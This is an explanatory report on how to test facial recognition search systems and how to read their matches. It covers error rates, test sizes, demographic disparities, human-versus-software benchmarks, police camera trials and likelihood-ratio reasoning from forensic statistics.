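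The galleries were small too, with at most about 18,000 photographs. Each contained only people of the same sex and racial group as the probe, which made the test harder than a random gallery of that size. But a national gallery would contain many more lookalikes. The method is also unlikely to catch an identical twin, since all the twin's photographs should resemble the probe.

It may therefore be more useful as a warning to reviewers than as a replacement for them. A reviewer who sees only the probe and the best match cannot know that the same man's other photographs ranked 4,000th. Knowing this could stop an investigator from pursuing him because of one misleading picture.

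### What a human benchmark could be

Human accuracy is a sensible benchmark for software that compares two photographs, but not for software that searches millions of them, which nobody can do by eye. At six seconds a pair, the pace of Carragher and Hancock's volunteers, one search of 1.6 million photographs would take nearly 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Someone who mistook just one stranger in 1,000 for the person in the probe photograph would have about 1,600 false matches. Software can beat that and still be far too unreliable for anyone to act on its results alone.

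Grother suggests that people may still outperform software on faces they know well, and estimates that a person can remember about 5,000 faces. A police officer who recognizes a local burglar in a blurred video has done a one-to-many search of her memory. Researchers could compare people and software fairly on this task by giving the software a gallery of the people a group of officers know, then testing both on the same videos, including some of strangers. This would provide a human benchmark for open-set search, but only for a few thousand familiar people.

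For a national gallery, the more useful comparison is with the process the organization already uses. Grother treats the software and the reviewer in a police investigation as a single system, whose false alarm rate depends on both. Testers could give the same probes to that system and to software working alone with a threshold, then compare how many people each wrongly identified and how many each missed. They would need the full gallery, because lookalikes from a larger gallery are more likely to fool the reviewer as well as the software.

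### A test of whether the score transfers

To check whether a one-to-one score predicts search performance, a tester could first measure the FMR within and between demographic groups, along with the FNMR, at the planned threshold. Grother's method uses the FMRs to calculate an expected FPIR for any gallery whose make-up is known, and the FNMR gives a rough estimate of the FNIR. The tester would then run real searches at the same threshold with galleries of perhaps 10,000, 100,000 and a million people. If the predictions held for every group at every size, a buyer could reasonably rely on that algorithm's one-to-one results, at least up to a million people. Otherwise, the buyer would need to use the search results.

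Testing searches directly is easier than the tiny FMRs in the formula suggest. A tester can create a non-mated search by temporarily removing someone's photographs from the gallery, as Bhatta and colleagues did. If 1,000 such searches of a 1.6-million-person gallery returned nobody, the tester could be 95 percent confident that the FPIR was below 0.3 percent for people like those in the test. The tester would not need to estimate an FMR of 1.9 in a billion or assume that the comparisons were independent. Measuring an FPIR close to 0.3 percent would take more searches, since even 10,000 would produce only about 30 false positives. The tester would also need enough searches for each demographic group, because an average could hide a much higher rate in one group.

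The test probes have to resemble the ones the system will receive, because results from mugshots apply only to mugshots. The owner would also have to repeat the test as the gallery grows and after any update to the algorithm, since an update can change every score. If a police force doubles its gallery and keeps the same threshold, it should expect about twice as many false matches unless the algorithm compensates.

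## Whether test results carry over to real use

In 2025, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the face recognition software that police use to search their national database of custody photographs. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), says that the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The people in the test came from acting agencies and the police cadets, and the testers retook blurred phone pictures. Police can't retake a blurred image from a shop's camera, so they can't assume that the software will do as well on their own cases.

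### What the testing standard requires

The international standard for biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795, distinguishes three kinds of test. A technology evaluation runs an algorithm on a stored collection of images, so testers can repeat it exactly and compare algorithms on the same images. A scenario evaluation has volunteers use a complete system, including the camera, in a mock-up of the place where it will operate. An operational evaluation measures the system at its real site with its real users.

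The closer a test comes to real use, the harder it is to know the right answers. Testers know who appears in each stored image, but nobody knows how many impostors got through an airport's passport gates last year. This is one reason most published scores, including NIST's and the laboratory's, come from technology evaluations. Claims that a machine beats people usually come from the same kind of test.

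The standard also requires testers to describe the system, the people and the images, and to report how often the system failed to process an image. The National Physical Laboratory treated such a failure as a search that returned no match, which counts against the software if the person is in the gallery. If testers excluded these images, software that rejected every difficult photograph could get a perfect score.

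Leaving people out of a test also affects what its score means. The laboratory left a pair of identical twins out of its false positive figures. The software never mistook one for the other, but it gave them similarity scores typical of two pictures of the same person. Edakoth and colleagues removed twins from their data too. Excluding twins is reasonable, but buyers should remember that real galleries contain them.

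The name of an error rate can be misleading. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that the false match rate (FMR) describes single comparisons, while the standard uses "false accept rate" only for transactions in which a person may try several times. If a gate has an FMR of 1 in 1,000 and allows three attempts, an impostor's chance of getting through could be as high as 3 in 1,000.

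### How many people a test needs

The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how large a test has to be. Suppose that a tester compares n pairs of strangers and the software matches none of them. If the true FMR is p and the comparisons are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, the tester can rule out any p that makes this probability less than 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the upper bound:

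p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Showing that a false match rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million comparisons without a false match. If one false match occurs, it takes about 4.7 million comparisons.

A group of 2,450 people forms about three million pairs, but pairs that share a person aren't independent. The tester would need six million people to form that many pairs without using anyone twice.

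Edakoth and colleagues tested four algorithms on photographs of only 2,087 people. Each algorithm made about 2.2 million comparisons, almost nine million in all, so only about two pairs of strangers would have scored above each algorithm's one-in-a-million threshold. With different volunteers, those thresholds might have been quite different.

The police database test had a similar limitation. Its 3,914 searches for people who weren't in the gallery used photographs of 401 people, or about ten each. At a threshold of 0.9, none of these searches returned anybody. By the rule of three, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is below about 1 in 1,300 if all the searches were independent, but the bound is only about 1 in 130 if each person counts as only one observation.

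The laboratory's margins of error suggest a figure in between. At a threshold of 0.8, it measured an FPIR of 2.7 percent with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, which is roughly what 1,000 independent searches would give. On that basis, the test at 0.9 shows only that the FPIR is below about 0.3 percent for a gallery of 180,000 photographs. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the real database holds more than 19 million. If false matches grew in proportion to the gallery, 0.3 percent would become about one search in four. This is a worst case, but the test can't exclude it.

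### When the photograph is poor

The National Academies advise that any accuracy figure should come with a description of how the photographs were taken. Grother uses the term "capture envelope" for the range of poses, lighting and sharpness within which face recognition should work. A threshold chosen on good photographs may not give the advertised false match rate outside that range.

People also have trouble with poor photographs, usually more than the software does. In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) tested 100 untrained students and university employees on 320 pairs of mugshots. The researchers kept one photograph in each pair sharp and shrank the other until the pupils were 5 to 30 pixels apart, then enlarged it for display. Participants had 15 seconds to say whether both photographs showed the same person, on a five-point scale from "no" to "yes". An open-source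 algorithm, ArcFace, judged the same pairs.

| Pixels between the pupils | People: correct | People: average certainty | Algorithm: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The algorithm did far better than people at every resolution except the lowest, where neither was useful. People could score below 50 percent because they could answer "unsure," which evidently didn't count as correct. They stayed fairly confident even when they were wrong more often than right.

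This is evidence against having a person take over whenever a picture is too blurry for the software. But the software also wrongly matched 21 of 32 pairs of strangers at 5 pixels, compared with 2 of 32 at 30 pixels, although its threshold was meant to allow one false match in 10,000. The researchers deliberately chose lookalikes, so neither figure is an ordinary false match rate, but the increase is still alarming.

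The experiment was also easier than a real investigation because its photographs were evenly lit mugshots that differed mainly in resolution, without the hats, shadows and odd angles of security footage. Each resolution had its own set of 64 pairs, so small differences in results between resolutions could be due to chance.

Poor image quality reduces experts' accuracy too. Merino and colleagues cite an experiment by Norell and colleagues in which forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance images. Their accuracy fell from 94–99 percent with the best surveillance images to 45–54 percent with the worst.

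Court documents summarized by Merino and colleagues show how much a real search can differ from a benchmark. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for theft, an analyst rated the surveillance image as poor but still used it to search about 49 million photographs. Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates. One ranked the photograph from Williams's expired driving licence ninth, and the other didn't return him. Neither listed his current licence photograph, which was also in the gallery. The analyst nevertheless found several features that seemed to match.

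One of those algorithms dated from about 2018 and the other from 2011. Grother illustrates the difference an algorithm's age can make with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched the photographs strongly, while two from 2014 failed to match them. A benchmark result for the latest version therefore does not show how accurate a police force's old software is.

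### Who gets wrongly matched

Part 10 of the standard, published in 2024, covers differences between demographic groups and requires two summary measures, which NIST explains. One is the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, so a value of 1 means every group has the same rate. The other is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

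The National Physical Laboratory's results show why a buyer also needs the underlying rates. The table gives the percentage of searches that found the right person when they were in the gallery, then the percentage that wrongly returned someone when the person wasn't.

| Threshold | Right person found | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Asian men | Asian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
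| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 38.5 | 15.8 | 20.9 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 8.4 | 14.9 | 26.8 | 71.6 | 38.6 | 48.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the rate at which searches for Black women wrongly return somebody is about 4.5 times the geometric mean of the rates for the six groups. At 0.70 it is only 2.6 times the mean, so the software looks fairer, even though the rate for Black women rises to seven in ten. At 0.80 the ratio can't be calculated, because the rate for white men is zero, which makes the geometric mean zero.

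A threshold of 0.90 eliminates the false positives in this test but creates a different disparity. The software then misses about 13 percent of the Black people who are in the gallery, compared with 9 percent of white people and 2 percent of Asian people.

A test at one setting offers little protection if users can switch to another, and the police also have reasons to prefer a lower threshold. Wilding and Boffey report that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

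Small changes to the match threshold can affect whether a facial recognition system's results are equitable. In a 2023 test of NEC's live facial recognition software, Computer Weekly reported equitable results at a threshold of 0.6, with one false match in 6,000 when the watchlist held 10,000 images. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reported a statistically significant imbalance at 0.58 and 0.56.

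A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real and harmful. At a threshold of 0.85, the police database software wrongly returned somebody in 1.2 percent of searches for Black women and in none of the searches for white men. The laboratory considered the differences at this threshold too small to be significant. The test included only 60 Black women, and the 1.2 percent was about seven searches, which could all have involved the same woman.

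Two other British results are encouraging but need the same caution, because how much they prove depends on how many people from each group the tests included. *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, by Science & Technology in Policing, reports no significant demographic differences at two of the three thresholds examined for Corsight's software. The Home Office made a similar statement about the algorithm it has bought to replace the police database software, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

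NIST can detect smaller differences because its demographic search test uses probe photos of more than 650,000 people. With one algorithm, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women. Part of this gap arose because the gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women. When NIST divides each group's FPIR by the group's size in the gallery, a gap of about 60 times remains, which is due to the algorithm. With another algorithm, no group's FPIR was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

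Better cameras won't necessarily remove the differences in error rates between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor photography often causes false negatives, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin or points at the wrong height for a tall person. But false positives differ between groups even in excellent photographs, partly because developers may have trained the algorithm on too few people from some groups. Critics are right that NIST's images are better than those in many real searches, but poor images don't explain the differences in false positives.

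The effect on the public also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory's original test used equal numbers of searches for each demographic group. The laboratory then recalculated its results as if searches followed the demographic mix of arrests in England and Wales, which is closer to police work. Black women made up about 1 percent of those arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, they would make up 9 percent of the people the software wrongly ranked first, compared with 37 percent in the original test.

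### Which people the machine has to beat

A human benchmark depends on the photographs just as much as a machine's score does. Merino and colleagues describe two tests of untrained people. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 people averaged 89.9 percent. The two photographs in each matching pair came from different cameras but the same session. In the Kent Face Matching Test, 60 people averaged 66 percent on pairs taken almost nine months apart on average, with less controlled poses and lighting. An algorithm that scored 80 percent on both tests would be about 10 points below people on the Glasgow test and 14 points above them on the Kent test.

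Time and training also matter. The examiners in the 2018 experiment by Phillips and colleagues had three months and their usual tools, while Merino's volunteers had 15 seconds per pair. But Merino and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were only slightly more accurate with unlimited time than with two seconds. Extra time may help trained examiners more because, as Edakoth and colleagues explain, they learn to compare individual features instead of relying on an overall impression. Many organizations employ reviewers who lack this training or the time for a full comparison.

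A University of Notre Dame study shows that human judgments of faces also depend on who is judging and whose face it is. The study compared commercial and open-source algorithms with 4,000 people, using 329 standardized photographs of faces of different races. According to the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, people and algorithms generally agreed about which faces looked alike. But the results depended heavily on the participant's race, the race of the face and the participant's natural ability. People with more ability agreed with the algorithms at least 15 percent more often.

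An average over all 4,000 people would be a poor estimate of how one reviewer will do with one face. Agreement with an algorithm also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the algorithms in the study often disagreed with one another and so can't all have been right.

For an organization deciding whether to drop human review, the most relevant comparison is with its own reviewers working under their usual conditions. But if those reviewers do badly because they have no training and only a few seconds per case, the machine can beat them easily, and the organization can use the results of its own neglect to justify removing them. A fair test would also include the best reviewers the organization could reasonably afford.

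### What an adequate test would include

Edakoth and colleagues, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, point out that no part of the ISO/IEC 19795 standard covers testing the machine together with the person who reviews its decisions. The standard concentrates on the algorithm's accuracy, though one part covers staff who attend the machine. Separate guidelines for forensic facial reviewers focus on procedure and treat the review as independent of the algorithm. The National Physical Laboratory also left human review out of its test, although more than one officer usually examines the software's candidate matches.

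Testing an algorithm and its human reviewers separately isn't enough. The four algorithms in Edakoth's experiment were similarly accurate, but people caught false matches from some more often than from others. A buyer who compared only the algorithms' scores would have missed this difference.

A better test for the police would start with images from real investigations, including those the software can't process. Testers would need evidence other than the face, such as fingerprints or DNA, to establish who was in each image. Solved cases may be easier than unsolved ones, so testers should also film volunteers with the kinds of camera that police images come from. They would search the full gallery with the software version and threshold that the police use.

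The size of the test should be measured in people, not photographs. The 1,000 error-free searches needed to show that the FPIR is below 0.3 percent should therefore use 1,000 different people. Testing eight demographic groups separately would take 8,000 people.

The testers would then run the same cases through the software alone, the software with the current reviewers, and the software with better-trained reviewers who had more time. Reviewers should have any other evidence they normally see.

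Measuring how often reviewers catch false matches also takes a lot of false matches. If reviewers approved 60 independent false matches in a row, the rule of three would show only that they catch fewer than 1 in 20. At an FPIR of 0.3 percent, producing those 60 false matches would take about 20,000 non-mated searches. Edakoth and colleagues obtained false matches more easily by comparing thousands of known people with one another and keeping the pairs that the software wrongly matched. A police force could do the same with its own software, then mix the false matches into its reviewers' ordinary work.

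## What base rates and likelihood ratios say about a reported match

A false match rate measures how often software reports a match when it compares two different people. A detective who gets a match needs a different number, the chance that this match is wrong. A false match rate of one in a million doesn't mean that each match has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. Lawyers call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy, because prosecutors have made this mistake about DNA evidence.

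### Bayes' rule and a worked search

Bayes' rule connects the two numbers. It is simplest to use with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. A 50 percent chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 75 percent chance is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

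Suppose police search a gallery of one million people for a robber. There is a 50 percent chance that he is in it, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The software never misses a true match, its FMR is one in a million, and it returns exactly one match.

If the robber is in the gallery, the software finds him, and he is the only match as long as no stranger matches too. The probability of that is about 37 percent. If he isn't in the gallery, the single match must be one of a million strangers, and the probability of exactly one false match is also about 37 percent. The general formula is:

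likelihood ratio = 1 / (N × FMR)

where N × FMR is the average number of false matches that the gallery-size formula predicts. Here the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and the match is right with probability one half. The search has singled out one man, but it hasn't made it any more likely that the robber was in the gallery.

This software correctly rejects 999,999 of every million strangers and recognizes the right person every time. No human examiner could come close to that accuracy, yet half of the software's single matches would still be wrong. With a false match rate of one in a billion, the likelihood ratio for a single match would be 1,000, and about 99.9 percent of single matches would be right.

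Misses make a reported match less reliable, because the robber may be in the gallery while the software returns somebody else. If the software missed 10 percent of true matches at a false match rate of one in a million, a single match would be right 45 percent of the time. If a blurred photograph raised the miss rate to 50 percent, a single match would be right 25 percent of the time.

### Nine wrong alerts among 1.38 million faces

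Live street cameras compare every passer-by with a list of people the police want to find. Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) gives the official results of a trial that ran from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Cameras on or near marked police vehicles scanned 1,380,882 faces in 43 places and raised 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect.

The police describe this as an error rate of 0.00065 percent, or one wrong alert for every 153,000 faces. That is a fair estimate of an innocent passer-by's risk of a wrong alert each time a camera scans her. But hardly anyone who walked past was on the list, and cameras that never raised an alert would have had an error rate of zero. An officer who has just received an alert needs the number of errors per alert, which was 9 in 292, or 3.1 percent. With so few errors, the long-run figure could plausibly be between about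 1.4 and 5.8 percent.

The individual comparisons were extremely accurate, yet about one alert in 32 was wrong. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Unreliable Facial Recognition Technology Will Soon Be Used by Police Nationwide* reports that the list held 4,000 photographs. If so, the system made about 5.5 billion comparisons, and nine errors imply an FMR of about 1 in 600 million. A longer list would make the rate even lower.

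By Bayes' rule, the odds that an alert is correct depend on how common people on the list are among the faces scanned. The cameras correctly flagged about one face in 4,900 and wrongly flagged one in 153,000, so the odds that an alert was correct were about 31 to 1. If the police used the same cameras where people on the list were 100 times rarer, correct alerts would also be 100 times rarer, but wrong alerts would continue at the same rate per face. The odds would fall to about 0.3 to 1, so roughly three alerts in four would be wrong.

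Something like this may have happened on a small scale within the trial. At the Perth Royal Show, the cameras raised 15 alerts from 223,749 faces, about one for every 15,000 faces, compared with one for every 4,200 elsewhere. If the rate of wrong alerts per face was the same everywhere, about 10 percent of the alerts at the show were wrong, compared with under 3 percent elsewhere. The police haven't published where the nine errors occurred.

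Results from London show the effect of the base rate more clearly. In June 2026, the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* that the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces and received a single alert, which was wrong. By September the police had scanned over 500,000 faces, still with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). In Croydon, where the Metropolitan Police fixed cameras to lampposts and buildings, Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 173 arrests in 24 operations.

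Both forces use NEC's NeoFace software. Across all the Metropolitan Police's deployments in the year to September 2025, false alerts per face were about as rare as on the railway, as the table below shows. The big difference was how many people the cameras correctly found, which depends on who is on the list and who walks past. The cameras' settings and positions may also have differed, so the base rate may not explain the whole gap.

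| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Wrong alerts per face | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 1 in 153,000 | 3.1% |
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | about 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% |
| British Transport Police, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 | about 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

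The Metropolitan Police figures come from the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), which gives the error rate per face, and Jacques's *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (2025), which adds the number of alerts. The force's record has improved greatly since 2020, when 87.5 percent of its alerts were false, according to South West Londoner, which also reports that 80 percent of the false alerts in the force's annual review involved people from a Black background. Interpreting that figure requires another base rate, the share of Black people among the faces scanned, and ten false alerts are too few to measure a disparity precisely.

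Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia wants to know how many of the 122 people arrested in the Australian trial are convicted, according to a *Guardian* report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial* (2026). That number would help in judging the arrests, but a court can acquit someone whom the cameras identified correctly. The lack of a miss rate is a more serious gap. It can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people on the list walked past without an alert.

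### From a similarity score to a likelihood ratio

An alert discards information about how far the score exceeded the threshold. Forensic scientists can keep that information by converting the score itself into a likelihood ratio. They collect many pairs of photographs known to show the same person, taken in conditions like those of the case, and many pairs known to show different people. The software scores every pair, which produces one distribution of scores for each group. The likelihood ratio for the case is the height of the same-person distribution at the observed score, divided by the height of the different-people distribution at that score.

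Imagine software whose scores average 0.7 for mated pairs and 0.3 for non-mated pairs. Both sets of scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 0.1. The calculation then simplifies to:

ln(LR) = 40 × (score − 0.5)

| Similarity score | Likelihood ratio | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/55 | 55 times more probable if the people are different |
| 0.5 | 1 | No evidence either way |
| 0.6 | 55 | 55 times more probable if the people are the same |
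| 0.7 | about 3,000 | About 3,000 times more probable if the people are the same |

With a threshold of 0.6, the software would accept 84 percent of mated pairs and 0.135 percent of non-mated pairs. If we know only that it reported a match, the likelihood ratio is about 620. That figure is an average over all scores above the threshold, and it is about 11 times too high for a score of exactly 0.6.

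Real scores seldom follow such neat curves. A common alternative is logistic regression, which assumes that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises in a straight line with the score, and fits that line to pairs already known to match or not match. *Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods* also applies the method to physical and chemical evidence.

### Calibration

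Likelihood ratios are well calibrated if a ratio of 100 occurs 100 times as often among mated pairs as among non-mated pairs, and likewise for every other value. With well-calibrated ratios and equal numbers of mated and non-mated pairs, about 100 of every 101 pairs that receive a ratio of 100 should be mated.

The AUC measures discrimination, not calibration. If a developer cubed every likelihood ratio, a ratio of 100 would become one million. The pairs would stay in the same order, so the AUC wouldn't change, but the new numbers could badly mislead a jury that relied on them.

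The usual measure of both qualities together is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez introduced in 2006 for software that recognizes voices:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over mated pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over non-mated pairs]

Each pair adds a penalty that grows as its ratio points more strongly in the wrong direction. A ratio of 100 adds 0.014 for a mated pair and 6.7 for a non-mated pair, and a ratio of one million adds 19.9 for a non-mated pair. A system that always gives a ratio of 1 provides no evidence and has a Cllr of exactly 1. A lower Cllr is better, and a system with a Cllr above 1 is worse than no system.

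Two hypothetical systems each judge 100 mated and 100 non-mated pairs and get one of each wrong. The first always gives a ratio of 99 for "same" and 1/99 for "different", which is perfectly calibrated for that error rate, and its Cllr is 0.08. The second gives a ratio of one million for "same" and one in a million for "different". It is also 99 percent accurate, but its Cllr is 0.20 because the ratios for its two mistakes are so extreme. Testers can separate the effects of poor calibration and poor discrimination by adjusting the ratios to fit the known answers as well as possible without changing their order. The Cllr that remains is due to poor discrimination, and the amount removed is due to poor calibration.

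Human examiners can be miscalibrated too. They usually give a verbal opinion, such as "strong support" for the claim that two images show the same person, and some laboratories link each phrase to a range of likelihood ratios. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, compared such phrases with examiners' performance in tests, including the 2018 experiment by Phillips and colleagues. For each pair of faces, they fitted a normal curve to the examiners' answers along a scale of support. They then combined the curves separately for all mated and non-mated pairs, and divided one total by the other at each pair's average position.

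In the 2018 experiment, the mated pairs received likelihood ratios from 0.89 to about 27. Counting the answers directly gives a similar maximum of about 26, since examiners chose "strong support for same person" in 158 of 684 judgments of mated pairs and 4 of 456 judgments of non-mated pairs. On a scale used by forensic providers in Britain and Ireland, "strong support" means a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 10,000.

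Aggadi and colleagues found the same pattern in two European proficiency tests. For the typical pair with a ratio above 1, 75 percent of examiners chose a phrase that implied stronger evidence than the calculated ratio.

Examiners' opinions may be stronger evidence in other cases, since these pairs were deliberately difficult and the ratios reached 264 and 506 in tests by two American providers. The calculation also pools many examiners, so it doesn't show how reliable any one of them is. But it is a good reason to distrust a verbal scale that nobody has checked against known answers, or an unchecked similarity score, however high the software's AUC.

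### What the standards require

The likelihood ratio now has wide support among forensic statisticians. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* lists the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) among the organizations that advocate it. According to ENFSI's guideline on evaluative reporting, examiners should consider the evidence under at least two competing propositions, usually one from each side of the case, and report how strongly it supports one over the other, not how probable either proposition is.

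ISO 21043, the first international standard for the whole forensic process, has similar aims. Its five parts cover vocabulary, the recovery and storage of items, analysis, interpretation and reporting (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, 2025). The part on interpretation (ISO, *Forensic sciences — Part 4*, 2025) applies to opinions from statistical models as well as from people. Providers must use methods suited to the task, document them, and justify any departure from them. But the standard only recommends that validation studies support those methods, so a laboratory might comply without testing its software on photographs like those in its cases.

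Part 4 also distinguishes investigative interpretation, which helps to generate explanations, from evaluative interpretation, which weighs the evidence for explanations already proposed. A candidate list is investigative, while expert testimony about a particular suspect is evaluative. *Best practice for forensic anthropology reporting* describes the standard as setting out the likelihood-ratio framework. But Part 4 also has a clause for categorical opinions, so it doesn't ban an examiner from simply reporting an identification.

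ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 5* (2025) also requires reports to be clear, transparent and complete. European accreditation guidance refers forensic laboratories to both parts, according to an *addendum to response to EA-4-23* (2026). In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator has issued its own guidance, which it describes as broadly compatible with Part 4.

### The dispute over DNA databases

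Statisticians argued in the 1990s about whether a DNA match is weaker evidence if the police found the suspect by searching a database. The US National Research Council thought it was, and in its 1992 report it advised laboratories to use some parts of the DNA for the search and present only matches at other parts as evidence. In its 1996 report, it instead proposed multiplying the probability of a chance match by the number of profiles searched. If one person in a million would match by chance and the database holds a million profiles, the corrected figure is 1, and the match seems worthless.

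David Balding and Peter Donnelly argued in 1996 that the evidence against the suspect is slightly stronger after a database search, because the search also rules out everyone else in it. An extreme case supports them. If a database held every person on Earth and exactly one profile matched, that person would have to be the source, assuming no laboratory errors and no identical twin. Under the Council's correction, that match would count as weaker evidence than a match in a small database.

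The search for the robber shows how both sides could be right. Before the search, each person in the gallery has a one in two million chance of being the robber. The match has a likelihood ratio of one million, which raises the odds on the matched man to 1 to 2, or a probability of one third. This software never misses, so the other 999,999 people are cleared because they didn't match. The only other suspects are outside the gallery, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, the same answer as before.

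Balding and Donnelly asked whether the matched man was the source. That claim has very low prior odds and a very large likelihood ratio (about two million in this example). The Council's correction applies to a different claim, that somebody in the database was the source, which here has prior odds of 1 to 1 and a likelihood ratio of 1. Ronald Meester and Marjan Sjerps showed in 2003 that both approaches give the same posterior odds, provided that each likelihood ratio is used with its own prior. It is a mistake to combine the large ratio from the first claim with the 1 to 1 prior from the second.

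The arithmetic from that dispute therefore applies to face searches too. A match isn't weaker evidence against a man because a search found him, but before the search there is often almost no reason to suspect him. If an officer already had grounds to suspect him before comparing his photograph, the prior would be much higher.

Balding and Donnelly's point about ruling people out is less helpful with faces. A full DNA profile that doesn't match almost always excludes the person, but a face search can miss the robber because he grew a beard or turned his head, so a non-match only partly clears the other people in the gallery. The chance of a false match also varies from person to person, which a single FMR doesn't capture.

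The 1992 advice was, in effect, to use one piece of evidence to find a suspect and a different one to test the suspicion. That is still a sensible rule for investigators, even though it wastes some evidence. They can follow it with DNA by testing more parts of the DNA, but looking at the same face again doesn't provide a second piece of evidence.

### Strength of evidence and the decision to act

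Bayes' rule divides a decision into parts that different people can supply. Testing can show how strong a match is as evidence. Investigators and courts know the rest of the case, which determines the prior odds. Legislators and judges decide how serious each kind of mistake is. In the expected-loss approach, the police should act when:

posterior odds > harm of acting wrongly / harm of failing to act

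If arresting an innocent person were 100 times as bad as missing a guilty one, an arrest would need odds of more than 100 to 1. The Australian alerts, at 31 to 1, would not meet that threshold. Stopping an innocent person for a short conversation does much less harm, so 31 to 1 may be enough for that. The Western Australia Police Force follows the same logic when it states that an alert is not by itself grounds for arrest.

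A likelihood ratio also has the advantage of not changing with the base rate. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* contrasts it with predictive values, such as the share of alerts that are correct, which do change. A laboratory can therefore measure the ratio once, and others can use it in many cases if the photographs are comparable.

A comparison with human accuracy can show that the software's answers are stronger evidence than a person's, but not that they are strong enough to act on. At a passport gate where 99 percent of travellers are genuine, a match with a likelihood ratio of one million gives odds of 99 million to 1 that the traveller is the passport's owner. For the man picked from a gallery of a million, the same match gave odds of 1 to 2 before the software cleared anyone else. The first match could reasonably open the gate without human review, while the second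 should lead an investigator to look for more evidence.

### Disputed priors and poor reference data

The 50 percent chance that the robber was in the gallery is the least supported number in the search. Nobody measured it, and a defence lawyer could reasonably propose 10 percent. The table shows how much this choice matters for a single match from a million people, assuming no misses.

| Chance that the culprit is in the gallery | FMR of 1 in a million | FMR of 1 in 10 million | FMR of 1 in a billion |
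|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 99.99% |

At an FMR of one in a million, the prior determines the answer. At one in a billion, the two sides can disagree widely about the prior and still reach similar conclusions. An expert can avoid choosing a prior by reporting only the likelihood ratio, or by showing the result for a range of priors. *Honey authenticity*, an article about detecting food fraud, recommends leaving the prior out because it would add a subjective element to a statement that should be objective.

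Jurors who hear only a likelihood ratio still need a prior, because they have to weigh the match against the other evidence. In *R v Adams* in 1996, the English Court of Appeal objected to asking jurors to work through Bayes' theorem with their own numbers. Jurors who hear only a large likelihood ratio may therefore commit the prosecutor's fallacy without anyone noticing. A plain sentence can help, such as "in a gallery this size, we would expect about one innocent person to match."

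An investigator can also count the same information twice. Suppose she sees from a video that the robber is a young man and treats only young men as possible culprits. She must then use the FMR for pairs of young men, which is likely to be higher than the rate for random strangers. Otherwise she counts the robber's age and sex once in the prior and again in the match.

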